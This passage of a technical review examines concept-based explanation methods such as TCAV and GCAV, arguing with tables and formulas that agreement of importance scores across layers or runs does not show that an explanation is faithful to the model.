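| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

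InceptionV3 has higher overlap than DenseNet201 under LayerCAM but lower overlap under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 has the lowest overlap of the three models under both methods but the highest correlation under both, so the choice of statistic matters as much as the choice of method.

InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM also depends on how the scores are averaged. The lead is 0.078 in the main results, which give tuberculosis more than half the weight although it makes up 4% of the test images. It is only 0.019 in the paper's significance tests, which is about what the results for each disease imply if every image counts equally. These tests compare images, not training runs, so they cannot show that the models would rank in the same order after retraining.

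A stability ranking can depend on how one computes the explanation, for TCAV as well as for heat maps. In Aslam and colleagues' results for skin lesions, for example, ranking the three image networks by agreement with the reference layer gives exactly opposite orders for SignalCAV and the SVM. The heat-map figures, which compare maps before and after fine-tuning, measure neither concept scores nor agreement between separately trained models.

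### Faulty explanations and real differences

Some researchers count any disagreement between models against the explanation. According to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, a heat map should depend only on the input image, so different architectures should give similar results. This is reasonable if the aim is to locate a defect in a scan, because the defect is in the same place whichever network is used. A TCAV score, however, is meant to describe the network, so a score that was the same for every network would give no information about any particular one.

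In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) made two models differ by training two copies of ResNet-18 on bird photographs with added pink squares. In the first copy's training data, the square appeared on 70% of the images of one species, the common eider, so it helped identify that species. In the second's, it appeared on half the images of every species, so it didn't help. Both copies reached about 34% accuracy. The first learned a concept that responded to the square, and they could not predict that concept's strength from the second copy's activations, although other concepts matched well. A method that gave "pink square" the same importance in both copies would be wrong.

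Less artificial differences between models are also common. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarities that 162 vision models assign to images into 50 dimensions per model. They scored how reliably each dimension recurred in the other models, from about 0 for chance to 1. The highest score was 0.54, compared with a typical 0.84 for repeated analyses of the same model. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to the similarities it assigned as widely shared ones did. But people found 78% of the least shared dimensions uninterpretable, compared with only 4% of the most shared, so concepts that people can name are probably more widely shared than most. The study covers only what the models encode, not how they use it.

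Retraining alone can also produce real differences. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that copies trained with different seeds had different explanations under both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods, and concluded that the copies had learned different features. The amount of disagreement varies with the task. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40% to 60% of the most important units differed between seeds, whereas *Explainability from Training with Applications to TCR-Epitope Prediction* (2026) found similar explanations across three seeds in immune-receptor models.

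The explanation is at fault if the disagreement is no larger than the run-to-run noise, disappears with a better estimate of the concept's direction, or arises only because the two networks' activations differ in scale, as can happen with an SVM. In the remaining cases, an analyst can change the concept in the inputs and compare the outputs. With AFNet, one could make the heartbeats in a recording more irregular and see whether all five copies become more confident of AF. If they all respond alike, opposite TCAV scores cannot both describe how the output depends on irregular timing, although the scores may still reflect different processing inside the copies.

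## A method trained to make scores agree

If disagreement between layers is a fault in the explanation, researchers can try to remove it through training. *GCAV*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, does this for TCAV. It replaces a concept's separate CAVs with one global CAV, which it uses to score the concept at every layer. The network being explained does not change.

The researchers attribute the disagreement to training each layer's CAV separately. They think this leaves analysts unsure which layer to use and leads to high scores at some layers for irrelevant concepts, such as "dotted" and "zigzagged" for the class "zebra".

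### From separate CAVs to one shared vector

CAVs from different layers have different numbers of components, so an analyst cannot average them directly. The first stage therefore trains an autoencoder for each layer. An autoencoder is a small network with an encoder that converts a vector to a fixed size and a decoder trained to restore the original. The fixed size is 4,096 numbers for GoogLeNet and MobileNetV2, and 2,048 for ResNet50V2 to save memory. Training maximises the cosine similarity between the restored CAV and the original, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

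The autoencoders train independently, so the hundredth number in one layer's encoded vector has no particular relation to the hundredth in another's. The second stage aligns the vectors by contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. Take an encoded CAV $a$, another CAV $p$ for the same concept at a different layer, and several CAVs $n$ trained on pairs of random image sets at the same layer as $a$. The loss is

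$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(a,p)/\tau}+\sum_n e^{\cos(a,n)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar vectors. A second term, with three times the weight, keeps each vector close to its direction before alignment. The contrast is only with random CAVs, so this loss does nothing to keep "striped" apart from "zigzagged".

In the third stage, an attention module weighs the aligned vectors against one another and combines them into a single vector. Each layer's decoder then converts this vector into one that fits its own layer, and the TCAV calculation proceeds as usual. The researchers call the resulting scores TGCAV scores. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for this stage is

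$$3\,\text{Var}(s_1,\dots,s_n)+\left(1-\overline{\cos}\right)$$

Here $s_l$ is the score at layer $l$, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine similarity between the decoded vectors and the layers' own vectors. The variance of the scores has three times the weight of the similarity. A count of positive derivatives changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent, and training uses the gradient of a smooth S-shaped function instead.

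The appendix describes the similarity term as a comparison with the original CAV, but the equation uses the layer's aligned vector after decoding, which the second stage may already have changed.

The loss also partly fits the CAV to the class it will be used to explain. An ordinary CAV depends only on the concept images and the random images, and the class comes in later, when the analyst computes the score. The fusion stage uses images of the class during training and adjusts the vector according to the resulting scores.

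### Results for 27 comparisons

The researchers tested GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, all trained on ImageNet. They scored three texture concepts for each of the classes "zebra", "spider web" and "honeycomb", at nine or ten layers per network. Each concept had 50 images, and the researchers repeated the CAV training with ten random sets of 50 images.

The SD, CV and range ratio fell in all 27 combinations of network, class and concept. Averaged over the nine class–concept pairs, the SD fell from 0.168 to 0.053 in GoogLeNet, from 0.096 to 0.045 in ResNet50V2 and from 0.108 to 0.034 in MobileNetV2. The SD fell by the largest proportion, 91%, for "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, from 0.218 to 0.019, and the CV there fell from 0.470 to 0.051. The SD hardly fell for "zigzagged" in ResNet50V2.

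| Network | Concept for "zebra" | Mean, TCAV | Mean, TGCAV | SD, TCAV | SD, TGCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| GoogLeNet | dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
| ResNet50V2 | striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50V2 | dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
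| MobileNetV2 | striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
| MobileNetV2 | zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |
| MobileNetV2 | dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |

The SD also fell for three concepts that are objects rather than textures, each with 500 images. For example, it fell from 0.132 to 0.102 for "bird" and the class "robin".

The range ratios are less reliable. The values above 1 suggest but do not prove that the researchers divided the range by the mean score rather than by the highest. With its ratio of 1.576, "dotted" in GoogLeNet would then have a range of $1.576\times 0.463=0.73$, which is possible. Dividing by the mean does not explain every figure, however. For "car" and the class "cab", the appendix gives a TGCAV range ratio of 0.103 and an SD of 0.098, but scores between 0 and 1 with that ratio cannot have an SD much above 0.05 under either formula.

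### A loss that contains the evaluation

The fusion stage minimises variance, and the SD is the square root of that variance, so the SD's fall in all 27 cases confirms that the optimisation worked. Neither the loss nor the three statistics compare the scores with a correct value, so the fall is not evidence that the scores became more accurate. The CV and range ratio add little independent support, since they measure the same spread divided by the size of the scores. The researchers also do not describe holding back any concepts or class images from training for the evaluation.

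A score that is the same at every layer has zero variance, whatever its value, and only the similarity terms discourage constant scores. When the researchers removed these terms from both the alignment and fusion stages, the scores for "striped" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet collapsed to about 0.5 at every layer. The scores were then perfectly consistent, but an analyst would have concluded from them that stripes have no effect on "zebra". The researchers therefore kept the similarity terms.

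They also varied the weights in the fusion loss for the same concept and class:

| Variance weight : similarity weight | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary TCAV | 0.783 | 0.185 |
| 1:3 | 0.820 | 0.192 |
| 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.172 |
| 3:1 (used for the main results) | 0.699 | 0.042 |

With equal weights, the layers disagree almost as much with the shared vector as with separate CAVs. With more weight on similarity, the disagreement is slightly larger than before. Sharing one vector is therefore not enough to make the layers agree, at least in this example. They agree only when the variance term has enough weight, and the mean score also falls.

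An experiment without the fusion stage supports the same conclusion. The SDs of the three "zebra" concepts in GoogLeNet were between 0.220 and 0.297, each higher than with ordinary TCAV. With fusion but without the alignment stage, they were between 0.052 and 0.139. No experiment tested the attention module without the variance term, so the benefit of attention alone is unknown.

The similarity term does affect the result. Going from an SD of 0.172 to one of 0.042 lowers the variance by 0.028, which happened when training at 3:1 but not with equal weights. If both runs found the best available trade-off, this reduction in variance lowered average cosine similarity by between 0.028 and about three times that, 0.083. The estimate is rough, because the published SDs may not match the variances computed during training.

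A loss of similarity this small can still change a TCAV score considerably. In a layer with thousands of activations, a CAV can be nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the cosine between them is $c$, removing the part of the CAV that lies along the gradient makes the derivative zero. The new vector's similarity to the old one is

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

which is 0.995 for $c=0.1$. Turning the vector slightly further reverses the sign of the derivative. If the gradients for most zebras point in similar directions, one small turn can reverse the sign for most of them. A decoded vector that closely resembles the original CAV may therefore have a very different score.

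Low variance between layers can also coexist with high variance between runs. In GoogLeNet, only pooling and a linear step follow the last layer tested, so the printed formula gives any single vector a score of 0 or 1 at that layer. If the published scores are averages over the ten runs, a score near 0.37 for "dotted" would mean that about four runs scored 1 and six scored 0. For the variance within each run to stay low, the other layers would have to score close to the same 0 or 1 as the last layer. The standard deviation of the TGCAV scores across runs would show whether they did, but the researchers do not report it.

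### Concepts that should matter and concepts that shouldn't

The researchers' claim that the mean scores stay broadly the same holds up fairly well. Over the 27 comparisons, the mean changed by 0.05 on average and by at most 0.144. The three concepts kept their order in eight of the nine combinations of network and class, and two concepts tied in the ninth. The means' average distance from 0.5 rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, so the main results do not show the collapse towards 0.5 that occurred without the similarity terms.

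The evidence is weaker for a second claim, that the method suppresses irrelevant concepts. The GoogLeNet results fit this claim, since "zigzagged" fell from 0.647 to 0.503 while "striped" stayed near 0.7. But in ResNet50V2 both concepts score 0.597, and in MobileNetV2 "zigzagged" scores 0.628 and "striped" 0.600. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether the method failed to suppress an irrelevant concept or "zigzagged" is relevant to these networks, perhaps because zebra stripes bend and meet at angles.

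A lower score also doesn't always mean a weaker effect. The researchers count the fall of "dotted" in GoogLeNet from 0.463 to 0.373 as a success. But if the null score is 0.5, the concept went from almost neutral to clearly counting against "zebra", whereas the score for an irrelevant concept should have moved towards 0.5.

Sometimes the method weakened a concept that ought to matter. In MobileNetV2, the score of "honeycombed" for the class "honeycomb" fell from 0.572 to 0.511, and its lead over "stratified" shrank from 0.098 to 0.003. The SD fell from 0.106 to 0.018, so by the paper's measures this is one of the clearest improvements.

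### Concept maps and manipulated images

Two other experiments measure something that is not in the loss. The first uses heat maps that show where in a picture a concept's vector is active. In GoogLeNet, the maps for "striped" from ordinary CAVs spread into the sky and the surroundings, while the maps from the global CAV stay closer to the zebra's body. The maps for "cobwebbed" and "honeycombed" also became more focused. Training doesn't reward any particular location, so the maps are better evidence than the fall in the SD that the global CAV still represents the concept. But the researchers judged the maps by eye and used only the concept that defines each class. Even a good map doesn't show whether the network's output depends on the concept.

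In the second experiment, they altered the "dotted" example images so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer moved closer to those of striped images. To a person, the altered pictures still represented dots. The scores for "zebra" changed as follows:

| Score | Targeted layer, before | Targeted layer, after | Mean of all layers, before | Mean of all layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
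| TGCAV | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The TGCAV score moved much less at the targeted layer and about half as much on average. The researchers attribute this partly to the use of several layers, which dilutes an attack on any one of them. However, the attack must also have changed the scores at other layers, because a rise of 0.44 at one of nine layers would lift the mean TCAV score by only 0.05, and the mean rose by 0.29.

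The test covers only one concept, one class and one target layer. Resistance to manipulation is also ambiguous, because a score that never changed would resist any attack. A useful control would replace the dotted images with striped ones and check that the TGCAV score rises.

### Tests outside the training target

Optimising an explanation for an evaluation measure does not necessarily make it worse. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, studied explanations that rank the words of a text by importance. A ranking scores well on one common measure if removing the top words changes the model's prediction a lot and keeping only those words changes it little. They searched directly for the rankings that maximised this measure on a film-review classifier. These rankings scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method they tested,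 and 0.006 for random rankings.

They were concerned that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law), so they also ran tests that the search had not optimised. When they removed words in the order of the new ranking, the model's decision changed after an average of 25.2% of the words were gone, the lowest share of any method. They then retrained the classifier on texts in which only certain planted words predicted the label. The new method found single inserted words perfectly, but SHAP did better when the informative words were scattered through the text.

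Zhou and Shah's measure is a better target than cross-layer variance because a ranking can score well on it only if it contains information about the model. Random rankings therefore score close to zero. In contrast, a TCAV score that is constant across layers has zero variance, the best possible result, even if it contains no information about the model. This makes independent tests even more important for GCAV.

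Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, provide a closer parallel because they also trained for agreement. They changed the model itself so that two gradient-based explanation methods would agree about which input features mattered, then checked whether methods left out of the loss also agreed more. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that LIME and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, ranked in the same order rose from 56% to 79%. The equivalent test for GCAV would be to leave one layer out of the variance term, decode the shared vector with that layer's own decoder, and see whether the layer's score agrees with the rest.

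Schwarzschild and colleagues also asked whether the explanations agreed only because they had become uninformative. They added random features to the data and counted how often an explanation ranked one among the five most important features. For LIME on electricity data, the share was 11.8% with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement, so the explanations had not come to agree by ignoring the difference between useful and useless features. An analyst could test GCAV similarly by running sets of random images through all three stages as if they were concepts. If these random concepts got stable scores far from 0.5, the method would be creating spurious effects.

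*GCAV* reports no such null scores. Its contrastive stage uses random CAVs, but as training examples rather than as a control. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* provides an example of a null test. It compares each concept's scores with 20 null runs and corrects the significance threshold for testing seven concepts at once.

The evaluation also lacks a test with a known answer. *ICON decomposition* describes a suitable design. It trained ten copies of VGG-16 to classify skin conditions, adding an artificial microscope border to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. It measured each network's reliance on the border by how much accuracy improved when the test images included it. The gain rose from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanoma training images had the border to 7.0 points when 90% did. An accurate importance score for the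 border at the final layers should rise with this gain.

The network trained without the border could not have learned it as a sign of melanoma, so the border's importance in its last two layers should be about zero. But scores based on ordinary CAVs and on SignalCAV both stayed high there. The researchers did not test GCAV, but its low variance would not protect against such an error, since a score can be wrong by the same amount at every layer.

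The same experiment illustrates the kind of variation between layers that GCAV might remove. *ICON decomposition* measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains. The border was visible in the early layers of both the clean network and one that had learned to use it, but only the second network carried it through to the output. Comparing early and late layers therefore distinguished a concept the network only encoded from one it used. This measure is not a TCAV score, so the result does not prove that TCAV scores should follow the same pattern. But a loss that penalises all variation between layers would also penalise this kind.

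Later work on the problem has used other methods. *ICON decomposition* discusses incoherent layers without citing *GCAV*, and Aslam and colleagues neither cite it nor compare their results with it. They increased agreement between layers in most of their tests by switching to SignalCAV, which they compute from activations alone, without using TCAV scores or training for agreement. *GCAV* compares its method only with ordinary TCAV, so it remains unclear whether its three training stages offer anything that a better estimate of each layer's direction would not.

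## What consistency shows about whether an explanation is right

A concept-importance score can be wrong in two ways. The layer may not encode the concept, in which case the CAV labelled "striped" points to something else. Or the layer may encode stripes, but the output does not depend on them in the way the score implies. Concept-detection accuracy is a test for the first error, and faithfulness tests check for the second. Cross-layer consistency detects neither, because it only compares scores with one another.

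Suppose an analyst swaps the labels on two folders of pictures, so that the dotted ones are labelled "striped" and the striped ones "dotted". The two rows of the example table then change places, and the explanation implies that dots favour "zebra" and stripes count against it. Both rows still have an SD of 0.050 and a layer consistency score of 1, and Kendall's W for the whole table is still 0.9. No measure of agreement between layers can reveal the mistake, because it affects the scores at every layer in the same way.

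Nicolson and colleagues found a less artificial case in their melanoma classifier. They trained CAVs for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular streaks, using random images as negative examples. The CAVs detected these concepts with only 50% to 65% accuracy, little better than guessing. Many of the scores still agreed across layers, and the irregular or atypical concepts scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. When the researchers instead used images without the concept as negatives, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% and the scores changed little.

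But the CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were now often more similar to each other than to any other concept. The researchers suspect this is because the opposite concepts share a set of negative examples. They concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful scores, even though the scores were consistent and medically plausible. The similarity was small (0.11 for the vascular pair), so the low detection accuracy is the stronger reason for doubt.

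### Bias and variance

Suppose that a concept has the same true score $t$ at every layer. The error at layer $l$ is $s_l-t=(s_l-m)+(m-t)$, where $m$ is the mean score. Squaring and averaging over the layers gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{n}(s_l-t)^2=(m-t)^2+\text{SD}^2$$

The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The mean squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the variance between layers, and consistency measures only the variance. For $t=0.8$, two sets of scores might compare as follows:

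| Scores | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The perfectly consistent scores have more than three times the error of the others. They also suggest that the concept has no effect, whereas all four inconsistent scores have the right direction.

If the true score differs between layers, forcing the scores to agree adds error. Giving every layer the same score $c$ produces a mean squared error of $(c-\bar t)^2+V$, where $\bar t$ is the mean of the true scores and $V$ is their variance. This error is at least $V$. The "blotchy" scores in the example table contain no noise, so their error is zero. Replacing them with their mean of 0.5 would raise the error to 0.025 and hide the negative effect at the early layers and the positive effect at the late ones.

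With noisy scores, some movement towards the mean helps. If each layer's score has independent noise with variance $v$, the expected error is smallest when the analyst multiplies every deviation from the mean by

$$\lambda=\frac{V}{V+v(1-1/n)}$$

The denominator is the expected variance of the observed scores, so $1-\lambda$ is the share of that variance that comes from noise. In the earlier calculation with ten runs per layer, noise made up about two thirds of the variance for "striped" and 7% for "blotchy". The "striped" scores of 0.90 and 0.80 should move to about 0.87 and 0.83, while the "blotchy" scores of 0.30 and 0.70 should move only to 0.31 and 0.69. GCAV penalises all variance between layers without first estimating how much of it is noise, and its researchers did not test it for faithfulness.

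A similar conflict arises when stability means that an explanation changes little after a small change to the input. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that a constant explanation would satisfy many stability requirements while being uninformative. Its proofs therefore also require local faithfulness, which rules out stability at points where the model's own behaviour jumps. The paper suggests smoothing the model or measuring stability away from such points.

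### The same mistake at every layer

Nicolson and colleagues created a stable but misleading score with their Elements data. They trained networks on three versions of the data. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

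The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. The researchers call this entanglement, meaning that a CAV labeled with one concept also represents another.

They then scored the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high at several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. The example images for "red" showed only the kinds of red objects that occur in the data, so for the second network they all showed triangles. Every layer's CAV came from those images, so a misleading score could be consistent across layers.

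The researchers argue that the second network probably did not use redness to recognise striped triangles. Of 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. A network that needed red would have missed the green and blue triangles. However, red could still have raised the logit a little without causing errors, because every red object in this data set is a triangle. Recolouring the triangles in the test images and comparing the logits would show whether it did.

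A method can also be perfectly repeatable simply because it has no random steps. An early example comes from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), which applied six explanation methods to four networks. Two of the networks detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files and one detected vulnerable source code. The study ran each method three times and measured how much the most important features overlapped between runs.

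Three methods that calculate importance directly from the network's weights had an overlap of 1.000 on every network. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which rely on random sampling, never exceeded 0.48.

The researchers measured accuracy by removing the most important features step by step and recording how quickly the network's confidence fell. They summarised each curve by the area under it, and a smaller area means a more accurate explanation. Plain gradients and integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path, were both perfectly repeatable, but on one of the Android networks their areas were 0.858 and 0.499 respectively. LIME slightly outperformed plain gradients when averaged over the four networks (0.582 against 0.600), despite an overlap of only 0.353 between runs.

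In this study, the two most accurate methods were perfectly repeatable, and the least accurate, SHAP, was the least repeatable. But access to the network's weights may explain both the accuracy and the repeatability. TCAV would also become perfectly repeatable if the analyst always used the same random images, but this wouldn't make the CAV any better.

### How to test faithfulness

The most direct way to test an explanation is on data where the right answer is known. The Elements dataset has a class for each combination of concepts, so a network can reach high accuracy only by using the concepts correctly. High accuracy is weaker evidence of this when some combinations are missing, as in the version where only triangles could be red. Even with complete data, the known answer describes how the labels were assigned, and an analyst has to argue separately that the network follows the same rule.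 A method that works on coloured shapes may also fail on photographs.

Another test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much performance falls. Warnecke and colleagues did this without retraining, by setting features to zero or replacing them with neutral values. The altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the fall may come from that mismatch. Remove and retrain (ROAR) avoids this problem by training a new model without the features.

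Retraining has its own drawback, because the new model can behave differently from the one the explanation describes. Suppose two columns of a table are identical and the original model uses only the first. Removing the first column and retraining would not reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the second. The test would then count against an explanation that correctly ranked the first column highest. For TCAV, the equivalent would be editing the stripes out of the training photographs, which is harder than deleting a column and may change other features too.

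A third test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Nicolson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues that used this test to show that some heat maps of important pixels are not faithful to the model.

A trained network's TCAV score should be compared with scores from many randomised networks, not just one, to see whether it stands out. Near the output, a single CAV can score 0 or 1 even if the weights are random, so a score far from 0.5 is not surprising. The same randomised networks provide a baseline for consistency. If their layers agree with each other as much as the trained network's layers do, the agreement comes from the architecture or the images.

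Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a score can depend on the trained weights and still be wrong. Different tests of faithfulness can also rank the same two explanations differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks each test down into which inputs it compares, how it assesses the model's responses, and how it combines the results. A report that calls an explanation faithful should therefore specify all three.

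### Stability and faithfulness in one study

In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) measured both properties for models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They used two sets of records from the tutoring platform ASSISTments. The 2012 set has about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students, and the 2009 set has about 241,000 answers from 2,062 students. The model, an ensemble of decision trees, used 13 features, such as the difficulty of the problem and the student's past accuracy. They ranked the features with a version of SHAP for decision trees.

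The researchers repeated the analysis on five splits of the students for each of three random seeds, and with two ways of handling omitted features in SHAP. The average Spearman correlations between rankings ranged from 0.989 to 1.000. Large gaps in importance between the features made high correlations easier to get. In the 2012 data, the three leading features had average importances of 0.594, 0.322 and 0.214, with standard deviations below 0.01 between runs. The splits also shared many students, so they were not independent samples.

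To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-ranked features, retrained the model and measured its performance on new students. They compared SHAP with permutation importance, which measures how much performance falls when one feature's values are shuffled, and with ten random choices of features. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. A better ranking gives a lower AUC after removal. Before removal, the AUC was 0.777 for 2012 and 0.786 for 2009.

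| Features removed | 2012: SHAP | Permutation | Random | 2009: SHAP | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.730 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.598 | 0.710 |

Removing SHAP's top-ranked features always did more damage than removing random ones. SHAP's advantage over permutation importance was small and sometimes reversed, as with seven features in the 2012 data, so the researchers claim only that SHAP is competitive with other reasonable rankings. SHAP's near-perfect stability could not have shown that a different ranking would do about as well.

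The removal tests also helped expose two faults in earlier versions of the study. The original 2009 file repeated an answer once for each skill it involved, so a student's "recent accuracy" could include the answer the model had to predict. Recent accuracy ranked first among the 13 features. In the removal test, the AUC rose from 0.805 with one feature removed to 0.817 with two, when it should have fallen. Removing the duplicates eliminated this rise and moved recent accuracy down to fifth.

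The other fault was that each training example's difficulty value depended on its own answer, which the model learned to exploit. One difficulty feature received about 36% of the total importance, while the AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until the researchers corrected the calculation.

In both cases, SHAP may have described the faulty model correctly. A model trained on leaked answers will probably rely on the feature that contains them. The removal test measures how useful a feature is to a retrained model on new data, which can differ from how heavily the original model relied on it. A failed test is therefore a reason to check the data and the model as well as the explanation.

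Padi and colleagues tested only rankings averaged over many predictions. They did not measure whether the explanation for an individual student was stable or faithful, and they call this the most important unfinished part of their work.

### Which measures detect a damaged explanation

A measure of explanation quality can be tested on explanations whose relative quality is known. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) did this by deliberately damaging explanations. They represented each explanation as a set of curves, one per feature, showing how the feature's value affects the prediction, then added random noise to the curves or shuffled the values along each curve. The test covered 13 real data sets, four types of model and four explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME.

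They compared six measures. Their own adds up the curves to rebuild the model's predictions and checks the result on new data. Faithfulness correlation replaces groups of features with average values and compares the change in the prediction with the features' importance. Infidelity makes a similar comparison for small random changes to the input. Max-sensitivity measures stability as the largest change in the explanation after a slight change to the input. Sparseness and complexity describe how concentrated the importance is on a few features.

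The first three columns of results show how often each measure rated the intact explanation above the damaged one, where chance is 0.5. The noise had a standard deviation half that of the curve when light and twice that of the curve when heavy. The last column shows how well each established measure agreed with the researchers' own measure when ranking the four explanation methods for the same model.

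| Measure | Light noise | Heavy noise | Shuffled | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| faithfulness correlation | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.452 |
| rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 | – |
| max-sensitivity | 0.957 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.035 |
| infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 | 0.433 |
| sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 | 0.012 |
| complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 | 0.003 |

Max-sensitivity detected damage well, so stability can reveal some bad explanations. Noise and shuffling make a curve jagged, so similar inputs get very different importances. But max-sensitivity would not detect two kinds of damage that the study left out. Turning every curve upside down would reverse every effect without changing max-sensitivity, and flattening every curve would give a perfect score.

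Max-sensitivity was also almost useless for predicting which of the four methods best reproduced the model. Its correlation with the researchers' measure was 0.035, with a 95% interval that included zero. A stability measure may therefore help detect noise without helping to choose a method.

Infidelity is designed to measure faithfulness, but it usually gave shuffled curves better scores than intact ones. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to its emphasis on the size of the importances, which shuffling preserves. Their own measure had no clear advantage over faithfulness correlation, and they acknowledge that using damaged curves as the test may favour a measure built from curves.

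An analyst could run a similar check on TCAV by adding known amounts of noise to the CAVs, reversing them, or swapping their labels at every layer. The last two changes would not affect the SD.

### One number for detection and similarity

Some researchers combine consistency with another measure so that a consistent but useless CAV cannot score well. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, define the stability of a concept at one layer as

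$$\text{stability}=\text{F1}\times\overline{\cos}$$

F1 measures how well the CAVs detect the concept. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the concept's examples that the CAVs detect). The second factor is the average cosine similarity between CAVs from repeated training runs (15 in the experiments). It measures how stable the CAV's direction is from run to run, not agreement between layers.

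They tested three image classifiers and three object detectors, with three concepts for each network. They compared full CAVs with smaller ones that average the activations over positions or over features. The results below are for full CAVs and for CAVs that keep only positions:

| Network | CAV | Cosine similarity | F1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | positions only | 0.832 | 0.659 | 0.548 |
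| Faster R-CNN (detector) | full | 0.638 | 0.873 | 0.557 |
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | positions only | 0.976 | 0.423 | 0.413 |

The first two products are nearly equal, but the CAVs behind them have opposite problems. The full CAVs detect the concept well but vary between runs, so using more examples or averaging over runs may help. The CAVs that keep only positions vary less but detect the concept poorly, and more runs would not help much because these CAVs lack information about which features are active.

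A classifier that ignores its input could score higher than the ResNet-50 result. With three equally common concepts, one that labels every example positive has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.5. If its CAV never changed, its cosine similarity would be 1, and the product of F1 and cosine similarity would be 0.5, which is close to both Faster R-CNN results.

The product of similarity and F1 is more helpful when both favour the same CAV, though the better CAV is then already clear from the two separate numbers. At the first layer tested in the detector YOLOv5, averaging over positions raised the similarity from 0.346 to 0.977 and F1 from 0.576 to 0.749, so the product rose from 0.199 to 0.732.

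Neither the detection score nor the consistency score uses the network's output, so even a product of 1 would not show that the output depends on the concept. Adding a faithfulness score as a third factor would make a low product harder to interpret. Reporting the three scores separately takes two more columns and shows which one is low.

### What disagreement can prove

The bias–variance formula also gives the best argument for measuring consistency. If all the layers estimate one true score, the mean squared error of their scores is at least as large as the variance across layers, because the squared bias cannot be negative. An analyst can therefore set a lower limit on the error without knowing the true score.

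If "blotchy" had the same true score at every layer, the root mean squared error of its scores would be at least 0.158, their SD. At least one of the scores 0.30 and 0.70 would be off by 0.2 or more, and at least one would have the wrong direction.

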